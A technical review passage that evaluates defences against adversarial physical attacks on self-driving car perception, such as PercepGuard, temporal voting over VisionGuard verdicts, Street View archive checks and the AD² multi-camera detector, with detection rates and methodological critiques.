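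On real videos from BDD100K, 5% of unaltered objects caused a false alarm, compared with 8% in the CARLA simulator. The network needed about five frames, which Man and colleagues describe as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But the videos they used had five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second, and the shorter delay is untested. A pedestrian walks more than a metre in most of a second but only about 20 cm in 0.17 seconds, which might be too little motion for the network to judge.

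The tests also included attackers who knew about the monitor, PercepGuard. With a 60-by-60-pixel patch in a 416-by-416 image, PercepGuard caught 100% of the attacks designed without considering it and 85.67% of those designed to evade it. When the network also received the car's own speed and the object's relative speed, it caught 99.35% of the evasive attacks. The extra information may not account for the whole improvement, because this second test used simulated data and the first used real videos.

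| Evasive attack | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Patch, boxes only, real videos | 85.67% |
| Projection over more than half the image, boxes only, real videos | 42.35% |
| Patch, with speeds, simulation | 99.35% |
| Same, attacker also falsifies the car's speed sensor | 85.26% |
| Same, attacker falsifies the speed sensor and lidar | 72.74% |

On real roads, the researchers mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle or projected images onto the vehicle from the car behind. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for the pedestrian on the screen.

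The monitor only detects wrong classes. It cannot detect a hidden object, which has no track to check, or a stop sign misread as a speed limit sign, which moves exactly as a speed limit sign would. For signs, it is mainly useful against those that move with a vehicle. When pictures of a stop sign on the back of the truck fooled the detector, the monitor detected every one.

After an alarm, the car should keep treating the object as an obstacle, because the alarm casts doubt only on the object's class. The pedestrian thrown into the lane in San Francisco didn't move like a person, and a system that deleted her track because of that mismatch would have made the same error as the Cruise car. If the detector suddenly labels a vehicle ahead as a person at motorway speed, gradually increasing the distance is safer than making an emergency stop.

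Several of the same researchers continued this work. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) validates an object through its estimated components, and reports that evading the check requires changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues) combines several kinds of reasoning to detect misclassified objects.

### Voting on whether a sign has been altered

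VisionGuard checks a single image for attacks by brightening it, running the classifier again and comparing the two sets of class probabilities. The probabilities should barely change for a normal sign, but a sticker that depends on exact shades may lose its effect. If the difference exceeds a threshold, VisionGuard reports an attack. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) extends VisionGuard to video by taking a majority vote over its results for the most recent frames.

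They prove a condition under which the vote beats a single verdict. Let p be the probability that one verdict is right and L the number of past frames. If the verdicts are independent and p is above one half, the vote is more accurate when

L > 2 × [ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²

The vote is wrong only if fewer than half the verdicts are right. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the probability that a sum of independent results strays far from its mean, to show that this happens with probability at most 2 × e^(−L(2p − 1)²/2). Requiring that bound to be smaller than 1 − p gives the formula. The minimum is 81 frames for p = 0.6 and 10 for p = 0.9. A caption in the paper gives thresholds half as large as the formula does.

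The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. A majority vote over three independent verdicts raises an accuracy of 0.9 to 0.972 and one of 0.6 to 0.648, by the binomial formula. The proof's assumptions are a bigger problem than the length. It assumes that verdicts are independent, but those on successive frames share the same light and the same sticker. It also assumes that the tracker never confuses one sign with another.

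Kaur and colleagues tested the method on phone videos of real signs, some with RP2 stickers. The table gives results for one classifier. A false alarm is a frame of an unaltered sign that the monitor flags as attacked.

| Past frames in the vote | Altered stop sign caught | Altered yield sign caught | False alarms, stop sign | False alarms, 35 mph sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single image) | 97.3% | 86.3% | 12.6% | 14.6% |
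| 3 | 98.8% | 88.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 89.8% | 11.4% | 12.6% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 90.2% | 9.6% | 4.2% |
| All so far | 99.8% | 83.3% | 7.0% | 1.4% |

If the verdicts were independent, a 30-frame vote would raise false alarms for the stop sign in fewer than one frame in a million, but the measured rate is 9.6%. Using every past frame lowered the detection rate for the altered yield sign from 90.2% to 83.3%, perhaps because wrong verdicts from early in a video kept outvoting later ones.

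In the same experiment, voting reduced recognition when single verdicts were usually wrong. A rival method recognized the altered speed limit sign in 34% of single images, and voting over all frames lowered this rate to 11.2%.

The videos favour the vote in a way that isn't visible in the percentages. They last 12 seconds on average and start about 15 m from the sign, so the camera moved at roughly walking pace. A 30-frame window therefore covered little more than a metre of the approach, compared with 13.4 m at 30 mph. At that speed, the decision point is also about 15 m from the sign, so the test contains almost no frames from the part of the road where an alarm could help a car to stop.

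Computing a verdict took 0.018 seconds and the vote a few microseconds. As with any vote, most of the delay comes from collecting the frames in the window, which takes about half a second for 30 frames. The tests didn't include stickers designed to evade the monitor. The monitor detects that someone has altered a sign but doesn't identify the original, so an alarm leaves the car without a reading. The car should then slow down in case it is a stop sign, and use the sign's shape or a map to identify it.

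### Old photographs of the same sign

A car could also check its classification of a sign against older images of the same place. Etim (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, proposes retrieving these from Google Street View, classifying them, and taking a majority vote that includes the current image. The defence restored the correct class in 100% of cases.

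The test used five signs. For each sign, the vote combined one current image, digitally altered with a shadow, and three older images. The classifier had already read all 15 older images correctly, so each vote had at least three correct answers out of four, and the current image could not change the result. The test therefore measured whether a small classifier can read clear daytime photographs of five signs, and five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

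Etim didn't measure false alarms, but a sign that has changed would cause one. In the test, successive older images of the same sign were taken eight months to almost three years apart. If a town lowers a limit from 50 to 30, three archived photographs of the old sign outvote the new one, and the system may go on reporting 50 for years. A newly installed sign has no archived images at all. Etim acknowledges both limits and suggests a warning when the readings disagree or there are too few images.

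The lookup need not delay the car, because the images for a planned route can be fetched in advance. For some signs, though, the automatic service returned images too coarse to classify, so someone had to capture images by hand. The assumed attacker can alter the sign but not the archive or the car's position signal, and the study tested no attack on either. Like a map, the archive is unaffected by today's glare and stickers, but giving it three of the four votes is too much. If only the archive shows a stop sign, the car should slow down, as it would for a map entry. If the archive and the camera show different speed limits, the car should follow the lower one until it finds another sign.

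### Consistency between cameras and moments

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained to recognize attacked images by comparing three forward cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments 0.05 seconds apart. One part of the network detects disagreement between the cameras, and another detects abrupt changes over time. The network sorts each input into one of four classes: normal, blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and ghost objects added digitally.

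The network made no mistakes on 4,450 simulated samples. None of the 1,780 normal samples caused a false alarm, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 0.17%. The car would run the check 20 times a second, or 72,000 times an hour, so a rate of 0.17% would mean about 120 false alarms an hour. All the test samples came from one simulated route, so they are less varied than one might expect from their number.

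The perfect score also applies only to the three attacks the network had seen in training. It doesn't show that consistency over time produced the result, because the correct label depended only on the current images. A network that ignored the earlier moment could in principle have scored just as well, and a larger competing detector reached 98.1%.

Sahu and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the monitor. They argue that evading it with sound or radio waves would require impractically precise signals, but leave testing this to later work. The delay is short, at one frame interval plus 0.16 milliseconds of computing. They suggest responding with a backup controller that brings the car to a safe stop, but haven't built one.

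In their driving tests, blurring one frame in 11 lowered one driving system's score from 100 to 36. A majority vote added to such a monitor would never report this attack, because ten of every 11 frames are normal. Counting alarms over several seconds would catch it. The size of the drop is uncertain, because the driving scores vary erratically and the other system sometimes scored higher under attack than without it.

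### What an alarm is worth

Real attacks are rare, so an alarm is weak evidence of one. Suppose a car tracks 500 objects an hour and someone has altered one object in a million. A monitor with PercepGuard's 5% false-alarm rate would raise 25 false alarms an hour. Even if it caught 99% of attacks, only about one alarm in 50,000 would be due to an attack. Ordinary faults, such as a wrong class on a dark night, would cause more alarms than attacks would, and they are also worth knowing about.

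A response that happens 25 times an hour must barely affect the drive. The car can save the recording, keep the doubtful object on record, ease off the accelerator or leave a larger gap. Hard braking needs stronger evidence, such as an alarm from a second monitor. If two monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both raise false alarms on 0.25% of objects. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, this rises to 1.7%.

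An alarm's timing matters as much as its strength. At 30 mph on a wet road, an alarm 20 m from a stop sign comes too late for a gentle stop. Engineers should score monitors the same way they score the aggregator, by the information the car had at the decision point, and include the harm from false alarms in the same drives.

Much of the useful evidence appears only over several approaches. If each car logs the distance at which it first accepted a sign, a manufacturer can compare many cars at the same place. If cars used to detect a sign at 40 m and now all detect it only at 12 m, something has probably covered or altered the sign. If one car detects every sign late, the cause is more likely to be its windscreen, camera or latest software update.
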